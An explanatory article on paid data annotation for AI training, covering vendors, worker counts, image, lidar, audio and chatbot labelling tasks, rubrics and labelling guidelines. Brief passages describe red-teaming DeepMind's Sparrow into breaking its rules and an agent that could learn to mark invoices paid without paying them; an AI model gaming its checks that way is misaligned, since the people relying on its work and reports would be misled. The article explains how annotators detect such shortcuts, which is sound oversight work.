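# Data annotation work for training AI systems: the tasks, the pay, and whether edge cases keep human labellers employed

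## What data annotation is and who takes part in it

Data annotation is paid human work that produces labels, ratings or written examples for training or testing an AI system. A label is the answer an annotator attaches to an item, such as "pedestrian" for part of a street photo, "angry" for a recorded phone call, or "spam" for an email. Annotators are also called labellers, raters, taskers or data workers. AI developers usually buy labels from a data vendor, a company that recruits annotators and sells what they produce.

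Any count of data annotation workers depends on which jobs it includes, because the category has no clear boundary. Content moderators decide whether a post may stay on a social network, and companies then train automated filters on those decisions, as *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) points out. Of the 81 African workers surveyed for that paper, 78 called themselves content moderators, and 18 of those also labelled data. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes paid likes and video views, because recommendation algorithms learn from them.

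### How a model learns from people

Suppose a shop wants software that can tell whether a picture shows a shirt. Annotators mark each of several thousand pictures "shirt" or "not shirt", and engineers use the labelled pictures to train a model, a method called supervised learning. The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a picture as a grid of numbers recording the colour of each dot, and calculates the probability that the picture shows a shirt. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. For each labelled picture, the training program compares the model's probability with the annotator's label and shifts every weight slightly to bring the two closer. A common measure of the gap is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the annotator's label. If the label is "shirt" and the model gave "shirt" a probability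 of 0.3, the gap is 1.20; raising the probability to 0.4 cuts the gap to 0.92. After many rounds, the model also does well on unlabelled pictures, as long as they resemble the ones it trained on.

The formula doesn't mention shirts, so the model learns what counts as a shirt from the annotators' labels, including their mistakes. The journalist Josh Dzieza tried such a clothing task and reports in *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023) that annotators were supposed to label shirts reflected in mirrors. If half of them had marked reflections "shirt" and the other half "not shirt", the average gap between predictions and labels would have been smallest at a probability of 0.5, and the model would have learned to give that answer for every mirror selfie. The examples therefore have to be labelled consistently. They also have to be varied (polo shirts, shirts outdoors, shirts on a rack) and number in the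 thousands.

Chatbots are first trained without annotators, in a stage called pretraining. The language model practises predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, or more precisely the next token, which may be a piece of a word. The arithmetic is the same as in the shirt example, but the label is whatever word came next in the text, so developers can pretrain on far more text than people could ever label. A model at this stage can continue any text fluently but has no settled habit of answering. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

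Annotators become involved when the model is fine-tuned on written examples. They write requests that a user might make, together with the answers a good assistant would give, and the developer continues training the model on this much smaller set of texts. The model learns to answer requests and to match the tone and length of the examples. Dzieza wrote about the subject again in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. According to excerpts from it in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, ChatGPT owed its fluency to thousands of people whom Scale AI, Surge AI and similar vendors hired to write such examples and grade the model's best responses.

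The grading is used in a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Writing a good answer takes time, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written either. So the chatbot produces two or more answers to the same request and an annotator picks the best one, a task known as a preference comparison. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate the annotators by giving each answer to a request a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

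The reward model can then stand in for the annotators. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version. A limited number of human choices can therefore affect how a very large number of answers are scored, and so can any bias in those choices. If annotators tend to prefer answers that sound confident, the reward model will score confidence highly and the chatbot will become more confident, whether or not it is right.

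### ImageNet and the start of mass labelling

Large-scale labelling became normal with ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in 2007 while at Princeton. Li suspected that image recognition needed millions of labelled pictures rather than tens of thousands. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree, with "husky" under "working dog", which is under "dog".

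The obstacle was labour. The team tried undergraduates first, but gave up after calculating how long the work would take. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) gives the calculation. There were 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, and three people had to check every picture, at a rate of two pictures a second. One person would need about 19 years, working without a break. The team also considered giving part of the job to algorithms, but objected that a machine-made dataset can only match the best algorithms of its time, whereas a human-made one can help machines improve beyond them.

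*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers used Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where anyone can post small tasks and people anywhere can do them for small payments, to label pictures. The researchers gathered candidate pictures from search engines, using queries in several languages. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them all. Each worker received a batch of pictures with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the pictures that contained the object.

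Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several of them judged each picture independently, with more workers for harder categories. At least ten workers voted on a first sample from every category, and the team used the results to work out how far to trust a given pattern of votes. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more voters. For the remaining pictures, the team collected votes until the confidence passed a set threshold. A separate group of people checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the pictures correct.

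In 2009, Deng and colleagues reported that ImageNet held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. By April 2010 it had more than 11 million pictures, according to History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers*. Li and Deng later reported that 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries worked on it between 2007 and 2010.

A yearly contest on ImageNet pictures showed the value of this labelling. Programs got five guesses per picture, and the best entry's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. The researcher Andrej Karpathy got 5.1% wrong when he took the test himself. Neural networks, which had been out of fashion, became the field's main method after 2012. Other groups took the same approach with satellite images, music and medical scans. Laboratories could now buy labels in bulk, and companies formed to sell them.

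### From the developer to the annotator

Dzieza divides those companies into three kinds. Some are outsourcing firms with offices that resemble call centres, such as CloudFactory in Kenya and Nepal, where annotators work under human supervisors. Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms that do annotation and content moderation with African workers. The ten still operating in Africa covered 43 of its 55 countries, and their clients were mostly North American and European. In the researchers' survey, 37 of the 67 workers who said where they worked had worked only on site. Nearly all the survey's respondents were in Kenya and most had already left the industry, so it does not represent workers across the continent well.

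Open crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Clickworker have no offices and let anyone sign up with almost no screening. Software does most of the managing. Dzieza places platforms that test and select their workers between the offices and the open sites, with Scale AI as the main example. Anyone could register on Scale's site for workers, Remotasks, but they had to pass exams and take training courses before they saw any paid tasks, and the company then monitored their performance. Several newer vendors also select their workers, mostly for professional credentials. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen of this kind, with customers including OpenAI and Meta.

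The chain between an AI company and its annotators often includes extra companies. The Egyptian workers surveyed by Raymond and colleagues had used Microsoft's own crowdwork site, UHRS, more than any other. But they could reach it only through other vendors, such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handled registration, support and pay. One worker said Clickworker held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a Guardian report on thousands of people who rate the output of Google's AI products under contract to a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi.

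People in the industry told Dzieza that buyers insist on secrecy because annotation tasks reveal too much about the systems under development, and a workforce this large is bound to leak. Vendors therefore forbid annotators to discuss their work, hide the customer behind code names, and split projects into pieces too small to interpret. In 2023 the websites of Remotasks and Scale AI did not mention each other, and most of the annotators Dzieza met did not know the two were connected. One woman in Texas spent her days talking to a chatbot code-named "Dolphin" before she found out that it was Google DeepMind's Sparrow. Little had changed by August 2026, when *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) reported on interviews with ten workers in China and Australia. They often could not tell which company they were labelling for, or whether a person or an AI system was checking their work.

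Ordinary advertising and job titles can also conceal annotation work. Pidoux and colleagues learned from union members that outsourcing firms sometimes advertise only "call centre services" and that a contract may say "customer service representative" when the job includes annotation.

### How many annotators there are

All this makes the workforce hard to count. The most quoted figure, from a Google Research paper that Dzieza cites, is "millions" of workers, with the potential to become "billions". This is only an order of magnitude. The World Bank has also spoken of millions, but for online gig work in general, which includes much besides annotation. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa. Cunyan Ma, a student who built an interactive map of the supply chain, complains in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI*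 (2026) that most knowledge of these workers comes from anecdotal reports.

Adding up the vendors' own numbers gives little idea of how many people do annotation work. Mercor advertises more than five million experts in its network, but the company told Dzieza for a 2026 feature that about 30,000 people worked on its platform in a given week, well under 1% of that total. Scale AI's claim of more than 700,000 graduates may also count sign-ups rather than active workers. Headcounts of outsourcing firms can be even more misleading. Pidoux and colleagues list one firm, Africashore, with just over three million employees, which is almost certainly an error because it would make Africashore one of the largest employers in the world.

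Double counting is another problem, since annotators move between platforms and may hold accounts on several. Many also work short hours. The Egyptian respondents averaged 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and nearly half had another job. Millions of people have plausibly done some annotation, but the number who make a living from it must be much smaller, and nobody has a sound estimate of it.

### The turn to professionals

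The mix of work has shifted since ImageNet, most sharply since about 2025. Dzieza's 2026 feature attributes the change to developers' worry that progress was levelling off. Training on annotators' grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies paid professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what good work in their field contains, for grading a model's answers.

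Mercor's history illustrates this change. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a jobs site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. Vendors now look for lawyers, management consultants, chefs, police sergeants and wildlife scientists, and one advertisement sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Malone (2026) writes in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that such jobs, some paying $100 an hour or more, became more common throughout 2026. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company wants Chinese AI developers as clients.

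Professionals have not replaced other annotators. Mercor's 30,000 people a week are a small share of a workforce in the millions. Most of the ten workers Yang interviewed still drew boxes around objects in pictures for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines, or annotated audio. Specialist tasks were rare and hard to get. Ten interviews are too few to show how the work is divided worldwide, but all ten workers said they were getting less work as AI improved, and that the tasks they still got were harder and took longer.

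## The kinds of labelling and rating tasks

### Pictures

ImageNet's annotators did the simplest image-labelling task, which is to look at a whole picture and decide whether it contains a given thing. A model trained on such labels can name the main object in a photo but can't locate it. To learn that, it needs labels that mark where objects are, and these take much longer to make.

COCO, a collection of 328,000 photos of everyday scenes, gives an idea of how much longer. Lin, Maire and colleagues split the labelling into three tasks on Mechanical Turk (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). In the first, workers identified which of 91 categories of object appeared in each photo. Asking 91 questions per photo would have cost too much, so workers first answered for 11 broad groups, such as animals. A worker who saw an animal then dragged an icon for each kind present, such as a dog or cat, onto one example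 of it. Eight workers examined every photo, and the team counted a category as present if even one of them had marked it, because the later tasks would expose false alarms.

Eight workers then put a cross on every dog in the photo, up to ten each, using a magnifying glass for small ones. A single worker then traced each dog by clicking points around its edge. Most people's first outlines were crude, so the team set a test for each category, and only about one worker in three passed. Three to five other workers judged every finished outline, and dogs with bad outlines went back into the pool to be traced again.

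*Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) converts the hours into time per object: 28.8 seconds to establish the category, 14.4 seconds to place the crosses and 79.2 seconds to draw the outline, or about two minutes in total. The 14.4 seconds is the combined time of eight people, so each spent less than two seconds per object. The outline took almost two thirds of the total even though only one person drew it.

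A box around the object is a quicker compromise. It consists of four numbers, and a model trained on boxes learns roughly where things are and how large they look. Annotators used to draw boxes from corner to corner, but the corner of a box around a cat is usually empty background, so they had to guess and then adjust. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a faster method, in which the annotator clicks the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points of the cat and the software draws the box. This cut the drawing time from 25.5 to 7.4 seconds per box. With the older method, ImageNet's boxes took 42 seconds each, including checking the box and looking for missed objects.

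To pass the training for this task, annotators had to draw boxes that closely matched known correct ones. Their score was the intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the pass mark was 0.84. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and an annotator draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000. That gives a score of 0.82, which is just too low to pass.

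Self-driving cars also need to detect where the road ends and the pavement begins. Boxes can't mark that boundary, so annotators give a category to nearly every pixel in the picture. For the street scenes in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), they worked from back to front, outlining the road first and then the car standing on it. The car's outline also marked the edge of the visible road, so nobody had to trace it twice. Each picture took more than an hour and a half on average, including checks. Annotators also labelled 20,000 pictures roughly, in under seven minutes each. Where the rough version gave a pixel a category, the careful version matched it 97% of the time, so the extra hour and twenty minutes mostly went into making edges accurate and filling gaps.

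Bad weather and darkness make this work slower still. *MUSES* (2024), which presents 2,500 driving pictures taken in such conditions, reports average times from 3 hours for an easy picture to 8 hours 40 minutes for a very hard one. After each of two rounds of drawing, a different annotator checked the result for mistakes. For the easy pictures, checking took half of the three hours.

### Depth and movement

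Many cars and robots also carry a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. Annotators put a 3D box around each object in the cloud, and the model learns from these boxes to estimate an object's distance, size and orientation. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (Lee, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical procedure. The annotator views the cloud from above, draws a rectangle around the object, adds an arrow for its direction, and then extends the rectangle vertically into a box that matches the object's height.

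Fitting a box around a car is hard because a laser only reaches the side that faces it, so the annotator has to imagine the rest. In *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026), annotators sketched a rough box, corrected it in three flat views at right angles to each other, and then checked it against a camera picture. Each box had nine numbers, three each for position, size and rotation. Twenty people worked on the dataset for about eight months.

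Lee and colleagues calculated from the records of an earlier set of indoor scans that each 3D box took about 114 seconds. Annotators can also produce 3D boxes without a point cloud. In *ToosiCubix* (2025), they clicked on named parts of a vehicle in an ordinary photo, such as its left rear wheel, and software worked out the box. This took about 70 seconds per vehicle, mostly spent choosing and naming the parts.

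Lee and colleagues reduced the human time to 3.7 seconds by asking for one click anywhere on the car and having a model draw the box. The clicks found 96.5% of the cars in the test scenes, but almost a quarter of the clicks did not land on a car that the original dataset had labelled. The 3.7 seconds excludes any time spent correcting boxes the model got wrong.

In video, annotators also have to keep track of which object is which. If two cyclists cross paths, each must keep the same number afterwards, because the model is supposed to learn how objects move and not just where they are. This work took the Kenyan annotator whom Dzieza calls Joe eight hours for a few seconds of driving footage, because he had to mark every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in every frame, from every camera angle.

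Software can now carry a label from one video frame to the next, which saves annotators time. *SAM 2* (2024), on a Meta model that outlines objects in video, reports that annotators needed 37.8 seconds per frame when they outlined the object afresh in each one. An early version of the video model reduced this to 7.4 seconds and the full version to 4.5. At six frames a second, ten seconds of video would take four and a half minutes with the full version instead of 38. For *CooperScene* (2026), a dataset recorded by several vehicles and roadside sensors at once, a detector proposed the 3D boxes, a tracker linked them over time, another program merged the viewpoints, and people corrected the results.

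### Models draft, people correct

SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, has the best-documented system of this kind. It takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAM 3* how Meta made the training data. One model suggests phrases for a picture, and the current version of SAM 3 drafts an outline for each object that seems to match. A checker then accepts or rejects each outline and decides whether any matching object is missing. If one is, a person adds, removes or edits outlines, mostly by clicking on an object and letting an older model trace it.

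People did all the checking at first. Meta then used their decisions to train two AI checkers, one for outline quality and one for missing objects. On outline quality, the AI checker agreed with the majority verdict of other annotators 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for a human checker. On missing objects, the AI checker agreed 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for people.

Many of the suggested phrases describe things that are not in the picture. SAM 3 has to learn to draw nothing for these, so the system looks for phrases that almost match. If the picture shows a Siamese cat, it may suggest "tabby cat", and it keeps the phrase if the current SAM 3 mistakenly draws something for it. The team timed annotators on pictures of food and drink, a subject it had not trained the models on. The table shows how many seconds of human time each pair of picture and phrase took.

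| How the work was divided | Object present | Object absent | Usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People start from the phrase alone | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People start from the model's drafts | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check the drafts, then correct them | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI checks the drafts, people correct them | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The fall of about three quarters, from 90 to 23 seconds, depends on the mix of phrases, 88.5% of which describe something absent. AI checkers cut the human time on those to almost nothing. When the object was there, people still needed two and a half minutes, only about a third less than without any help. Drafts alone saved hardly any time. Most of the gain came from splitting the job into simple questions and then giving those questions to a model.

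In video, drafts made the work slower. Annotators who started from the phrase alone took about 38 minutes per video and phrase. Those who checked and corrected drafts took about 54 minutes but found 9% more objects. People checked all of the video data, but for still pictures Carion and colleagues also produced a set of 39 million images that no one checked or corrected.

### Text and sound

In most text tasks, the annotator reads a message and picks a category from a list, often within seconds. Dzieza met people who sorted new kinds of spam and others who identified types of purchase from lines on credit card statements. For audio, one annotator labelled the emotions of people phoning to order pizza, and others decided whether a distorted snippet of speech came from a person or a robot.

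In transcription, the annotator listens to a recording and types what was said, often marking who is speaking, when each sentence starts and which words are unclear. This usually takes several times as long as the recording, because people speak faster than most people type and difficult passages need replaying. A speech recogniser trained on the transcripts learns which sounds go with which words. As with picture outlines, a model can write a first draft for the annotator to correct. This works well for clear speech, but a heavy accent or two people talking at once may cause so many errors that starting again is quicker.

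In harmful-content tasks, the annotator reads a text or watches a clip and decides whether it contains, for example, threats or sexual abuse, and sometimes how severe the content is. Developers use the labels to train filters that screen people's posts or a chatbot's answers. Dzieza mentions workers at the vendor Sama who labelled toxic text so that ChatGPT could detect it. The steps are as simple as those for sorting spam, but labelling the material exposes the annotator to it.

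### Chatbots

Dzieza says the written examples for fine-tuning a chatbot include questions with correct answers, descriptions of computer programs with working code, and requests for help with a crime followed by polite refusals. The chatbot learns to imitate the replies word by word, so it may also learn any factual errors they contain.

The woman in Texas who talked to "Dolphin", whom Dzieza calls Anna, did preference comparisons. She typed a message, Sparrow produced two replies, and she picked the better one and explained her choice in writing. She then had to think of something else to say, so she kept a notebook with two pages of topics from Google, which she hoped would last her a seven-hour day. She was supposed to consider whether each reply was accurate, helpful and harmless. These criteria could conflict, since good instructions for making a bomb are helpful but not harmless. She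 had to choose a reply even when both were bad, which was often, and about half of those times she also wrote a better one herself.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly different version of the task, which DeepMind gave to raters in Britain. The rater saw an unfinished conversation and chose one of two to five possible next messages, which then became part of the conversation. A model also wrote the user's messages. Some replies from Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, came with an extract from a web page, and raters judged whether the extract supported the reply's claims.

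DeepMind trained its reward models on about 73,000 comparisons, roughly a third of them from an earlier project. With more than two replies, the probability that the rater chooses reply *b* becomes e^(r_b) divided by the sum of e^(r_i) over all the replies. If four replies have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the reward model gives the top one a 61% chance of being chosen. Raters could also mark every reply as bad. The training program treated this as choosing an imaginary extra reply with a score of 0, which was about average, and so pushed the real replies' scores below 0.

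Rare but serious failures seldom come up in ordinary conversation, so preference comparisons reveal little about them. Developers therefore pay people to provoke such failures, a practice known as red teaming or adversarial probing. DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. The annotator received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it through reasonable conversation, then rated the outcome on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

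Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 of these conversations. It was easy to get Sparrow and its earlier versions to claim feelings, and annotators judged the rule against doing so broken in 41% of ratings, compared with 8% for the rule about legal advice. The team used the ratings to train another reward model, which takes a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. After training with both kinds of reward, Sparrow broke the rule being tested in 8% of probing conversations.

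Because some rules concerned threats and insults, DeepMind asked annotators how the work affected them. Among people who tried to provoke the model, 2.3% of 533 surveys reported a worse effect on well-being than similar work without harmful language. Among people who read and rated finished conversations, 6.2% of 209 surveys did. An earlier study of toxic text by other researchers had found 62.3%. DeepMind's annotators could skip any rule without penalty, which may have helped, but raters who skipped a conversation had usually already read some of it.

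An annotator Dzieza calls Lewis invented complicated scenarios to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice, and also held technical conversations that required a lot of research. He found the work satisfying but stopped after four hours at a stretch because he started making mistakes when he was tired.

### Rubrics

All these tasks depend on the annotator recognising a good answer fairly quickly, which isn't possible with long professional work. Comparing two ten-page contracts takes hours, and the resulting choice doesn't show the developer what was wrong with the rejected one. A program can't do the comparison either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, notes that for most real-world tasks no program can verify that an answer is correct. Rubrics spread because they avoid both problems. An expert divides the judgement into small questions,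 which a model can then answer for any number of attempts.

Take a short legal memo. A bakery ordered flour for delivery on 1 March, and it arrived on 10 March. The contract has 12 clauses. One allows the buyer to cancel if a delivery is more than seven days late, as long as written notice reaches the supplier within five days of delivery. Another says that a buyer who has used the goods may no longer cancel. The bakery has opened two sacks. It asks its lawyer for a one-page memo on whether it can cancel, and a lawyer working as an annotator might write this rubric for grading a model's attempt:

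| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Concludes that the late delivery gave the bakery a right to cancel | +10 |
| Gives 15 March as the deadline for written notice | +8 |
| Warns that opening the two sacks may have ended the right to cancel | +7 |
| Advises the bakery to stop using the flour | +3 |
| Fits on one page | +2 |
| Suggests that a phone call would be sufficient notice | −8 |
| Cites a clause with a number above 12 | −5 |

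The score is usually the total points for the criteria that apply, divided by the total positive points available, here 30. Suppose a model's memo gets the right to cancel and the deadline correct and fits on one page, but overlooks the sacks and cites an invented "clause 14". It earns 10 + 8 + 2 − 5 = 15 points, a score of 0.5. A second attempt that mentions the sacks and invents nothing earns 27 points, or 0.9. In training, the program makes the model more likely to write memos like the second one. But the rubric can only reward what its author thought of, so a memo gets no points for a sound argument that the lawyer missed.

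*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses this scoring method, taken from HealthBench, an earlier set of medical tasks with rubrics. For this Scale AI project, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 legal and financial tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each. They first decided how serious each criterion was, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then gave it a number between −10 and +10. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information needed for grading. The last line of the bakery rubric therefore gives the number 12, so the grader doesn't have to look up the contract.

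With criteria this narrow, the grader does not have to be a lawyer. Akyürek and colleagues had experts and models grade the same answers to 101 tasks, and two of the three models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Experts who had not written the rubrics also reviewed them and accepted 93.9% of the criteria. That figure only measures whether the criteria present were justified, and missing criteria are harder to notice.

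*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more people per task. For each of 872 Chinese legal questions, three legal experts separately wrote a reference answer and then a rubric based on it. The team merged the three versions into a final rubric, with an average of 19 criteria. They then tested each rubric on answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. If the small model outscored the large one, they suspected the rubric was faulty. An AI tool suggested repairs, which experts approved or rejected. The team dropped questions that still didn't separate good answers from bad ones, which left 649. The test is practical but slightly circular, since it tends to remove questions on which a bigger model really does worse.

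Rubrics can help even where an automatic test exists. The survey describes a mathematics project that used rubrics to deduct points for false steps in the reasoning, which a test of the final answer would have missed. Models can also write some of the rubrics. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers had models write 7 to 20 criteria per question in medicine and science, because human rubrics in those fields were scarce. The models worked from reference answers in existing datasets, which supplied the human knowledge.

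### Simulated workplaces and filmed chores

Raters can use a rubric to judge a finished text such as a memo. AI developers also want agents, which are models that carry out a job by using software. An agent learning by trial and error in a real company's accounts would do a lot of damage, so vendors build simulated workplaces for training. Engineers make working copies of an email program, a calendar or an accounting system. People who know the job then fill them with realistic material, including common complications like two customers with almost the same name or an invoice sent twice.

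The annotator then writes an assignment, such as paying all the invoices due this week, and a way to mark it. A program can do part of the marking by checking that the accounts show the right invoices as paid and the duplicate as unpaid, and that nothing else has changed. A rubric covers what the program can't judge, such as whether the agent's email to the supplier about the duplicate was clear and polite. The agent attempts the assignment many times, the simulation is reset after each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores.

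If the program that checks an agent's work only tests whether invoices are marked as paid, the agent may learn to mark them as paid without sending any money. Annotators therefore read the agent's attempts to look for shortcuts that score well. They also do the assignment themselves to make sure it is possible. This work involves producing far fewer items than drawing boxes does, but each item needs much more thought.

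To train robots, companies pay people to film themselves doing housework. The web is full of text for language models to learn from, but it contains little close-up footage of hands doing chores. The worker straps a phone or small camera to their head and folds laundry or loads a dishwasher, keeping both hands in view. Other annotators may cut the recording into steps and describe each one, for instance "picks up the plate" or "turns it over". A model trained on many such videos can learn the order of the steps and how hands approach an object.

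A robot can't learn everything from videos of people doing chores, because a video doesn't record how hard the fingers press, and a robot's gripper is not shaped like a hand. So developers also pay operators to steer a robot by remote control while it does the same chores. The robot's sensors record the movements and forces directly, but each operator needs a robot, whereas almost anyone can film themselves washing up.

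## Labelling guidelines and why they grow so long

Labelling guidelines are the written rules for deciding what counts, such as whether annotators should draw a box around a car on a billboard. The buyer's engineers usually decide what they want, and the vendor passes the rules on to its annotators.

Most guidelines define each category and then list borderline cases that annotators should include or leave out. For "car", the definition might be a motor vehicle with four wheels that carries up to nine people, with rules to include parked cars and leave out toy cars. Pictures show correct and incorrect labels. A tie-breaking rule may cover cases that remain doubtful, such as choosing "van" whenever a vehicle could be either a car or a van.

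### From one rule to 43 pages

The clothing task that Dzieza tried on Remotasks began with a seemingly self-explanatory rule: label real items that people can wear. The sample pictures of an advert for trainers, a person in a Star Wars helmet and mannequins in dresses contained items to label, while those of the robot C-3PO, a Disney princess and a cartoon shoe with eyes did not.

A qualifying test came next, and Dzieza got the first question wrong. It showed a magazine with photos of women in dresses. Nobody can wear a photograph, so it seemed obvious to leave the dresses out, but the correct answer was to label them. In the next picture, a woman was taking a selfie in front of a mirror. Her blouse and shorts counted as clothing, and so did their reflections. Only after passing the test did the journalist discover how long the full guidelines were. They came to 43 printed pages, with rules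 like these:

| Label | Do not label |
|---|---|
| Shoes | Flippers |
| Leggings | Tights |
| Costumes | Armour |
| Clothes in a photograph | Clothes in a cartoon |
| Clothes reflected in a mirror | Open suitcases full of clothes |
| Clothes on a mannequin | Towels, even if someone is wearing one |

Most of these rules can't be worked out from the first one, so annotators have to know what the engineers decided. Flippers and a towel around someone's waist, for example, both seem to fit the first rule, because people can wear flippers and the towel is a real item worn by a real person.

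A former Scale employee told Dzieza that the rules start out simple, but when the first thousand pictures come back, the engineers notice something they hadn't considered and begin to argue. Suppose the first rule is to label every shirt. In the first batch, some annotators label shirts in mirrors and others don't, because the rule doesn't mention reflections. One engineer wants to include them because the software should find every visible shirt, while another wants to leave them out because it should count how many shirts a person owns. They decide to include reflections, and the vendor adds a line to the guidelines. Annotators then have to recheck the mirror pictures they have already labelled so that the old labels match the new ones.

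The same loop exists in more orderly settings. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text and speech collections to researchers, works with annotators it trusts. They label part of the data, discuss borderline cases and disagreements until they reach a consensus, update the guidelines and start again.

Later rounds of this loop tend to turn up rarer things. If one picture in 100 has a mirror in it, a first batch of 1,000 will contain about ten, so the problem comes up at once. If one in 10,000 has an open suitcase in it, the first batch has only about a 10% chance of containing any, but a full set of 200,000 will contain about 20. A larger dataset therefore tends to need a longer manual, even if the category stays the same.

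Guidelines are probably also longer because vendors often hide the customer and the product from annotators. Pradhan and colleagues discuss the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which is hard to answer when the image shows a wolf, a wax model or a dog that is mostly out of the frame. The right answer depends on what the labels are for. The developer of a self-driving car may care only about animals the car has to avoid, while an online shop may also want toy dogs labelled. An annotator who knew the purpose could settle many such cases alone. When the purpose is hidden, the engineers have to write rules for these cases instead.

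### Why buyers prefer consistency to common sense

Someone asked to tag the shirts in a photo would probably skip a shirt's reflection, knowing that it isn't a real shirt. An untrained model can't tell the two apart, because their pixels look the same.

The buyer could have told annotators either to label reflections of shirts or to leave them out. Dzieza concludes that a model won't work if annotators label shirts but not their reflections, which is too strong. If annotators always left reflections out, a neural network could learn to use clues around the shirt, such as the mirror's frame. Leaving the choice to each annotator's common sense causes trouble, because the label then depends on who happened to get the picture, and the model isn't told who that was.

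Taking a vote among several annotators doesn't fully solve this. Pradhan and colleagues point out that voting removes mistakes that annotators make independently but can amplify the ones they share. If four out of five skip reflections because that seems sensible, the vote will produce consistent labels that the buyer doesn't want.

This explanation dates from 2023 and applies to models that learn a category from thousands of labelled examples. Many newer models can follow written instructions, so a developer can tell one that reflections count. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tried this in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, using GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models to find the names of diseases, chemicals and the like in medical abstracts. The models did better when the prompt included the guidelines that human annotators had used, and models that reason before answering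 did better than those that don't.

The guidelines also had gaps when models used them. In one case, a model kept skipping conditions in lists, such as "patients with anaemia, lymphadenopathy and rash". Kim and colleagues had a model compare such mistakes with the reference labels for ten abstracts and write a rule to prevent them. This added a section requiring annotators to label each condition in a list separately, with its own exceptions. The manual grew much as the clothing manual had, except that the program discarded any revision that didn't improve the score.

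Models that follow instructions therefore need fewer consistent examples, but someone still has to make the decisions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) shows what can happen when no one does. People and models labelled sentences that express an evaluation, but the guidelines didn't say whether to count only explicit judgements, such as "the soup was awful", or also implied ones, such as "the soup arrived cold". Agreement was too low for either the human or the machine labels to be reliable training data. The missing rule may not be the only reason, since none of the human annotators was a native English speaker.

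Consistency also matters when developers test a model. If annotators label one reflection of a shirt as a shirt in the answer key and leave the next unlabelled, even a perfect model will lose points, and developers can't tell a model's mistakes from the annotators'.

### Google's manual for search raters

Most labelling guidelines are confidential, but Google publishes the ones for the people who rate its search results. The September 2025 edition of Google's *General Guidelines* has 182 pages and was still current in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026). In 2023 Google put the number of raters at about 16,000, all working for outside vendors. Raters have to pass a test on the guidelines before they start.

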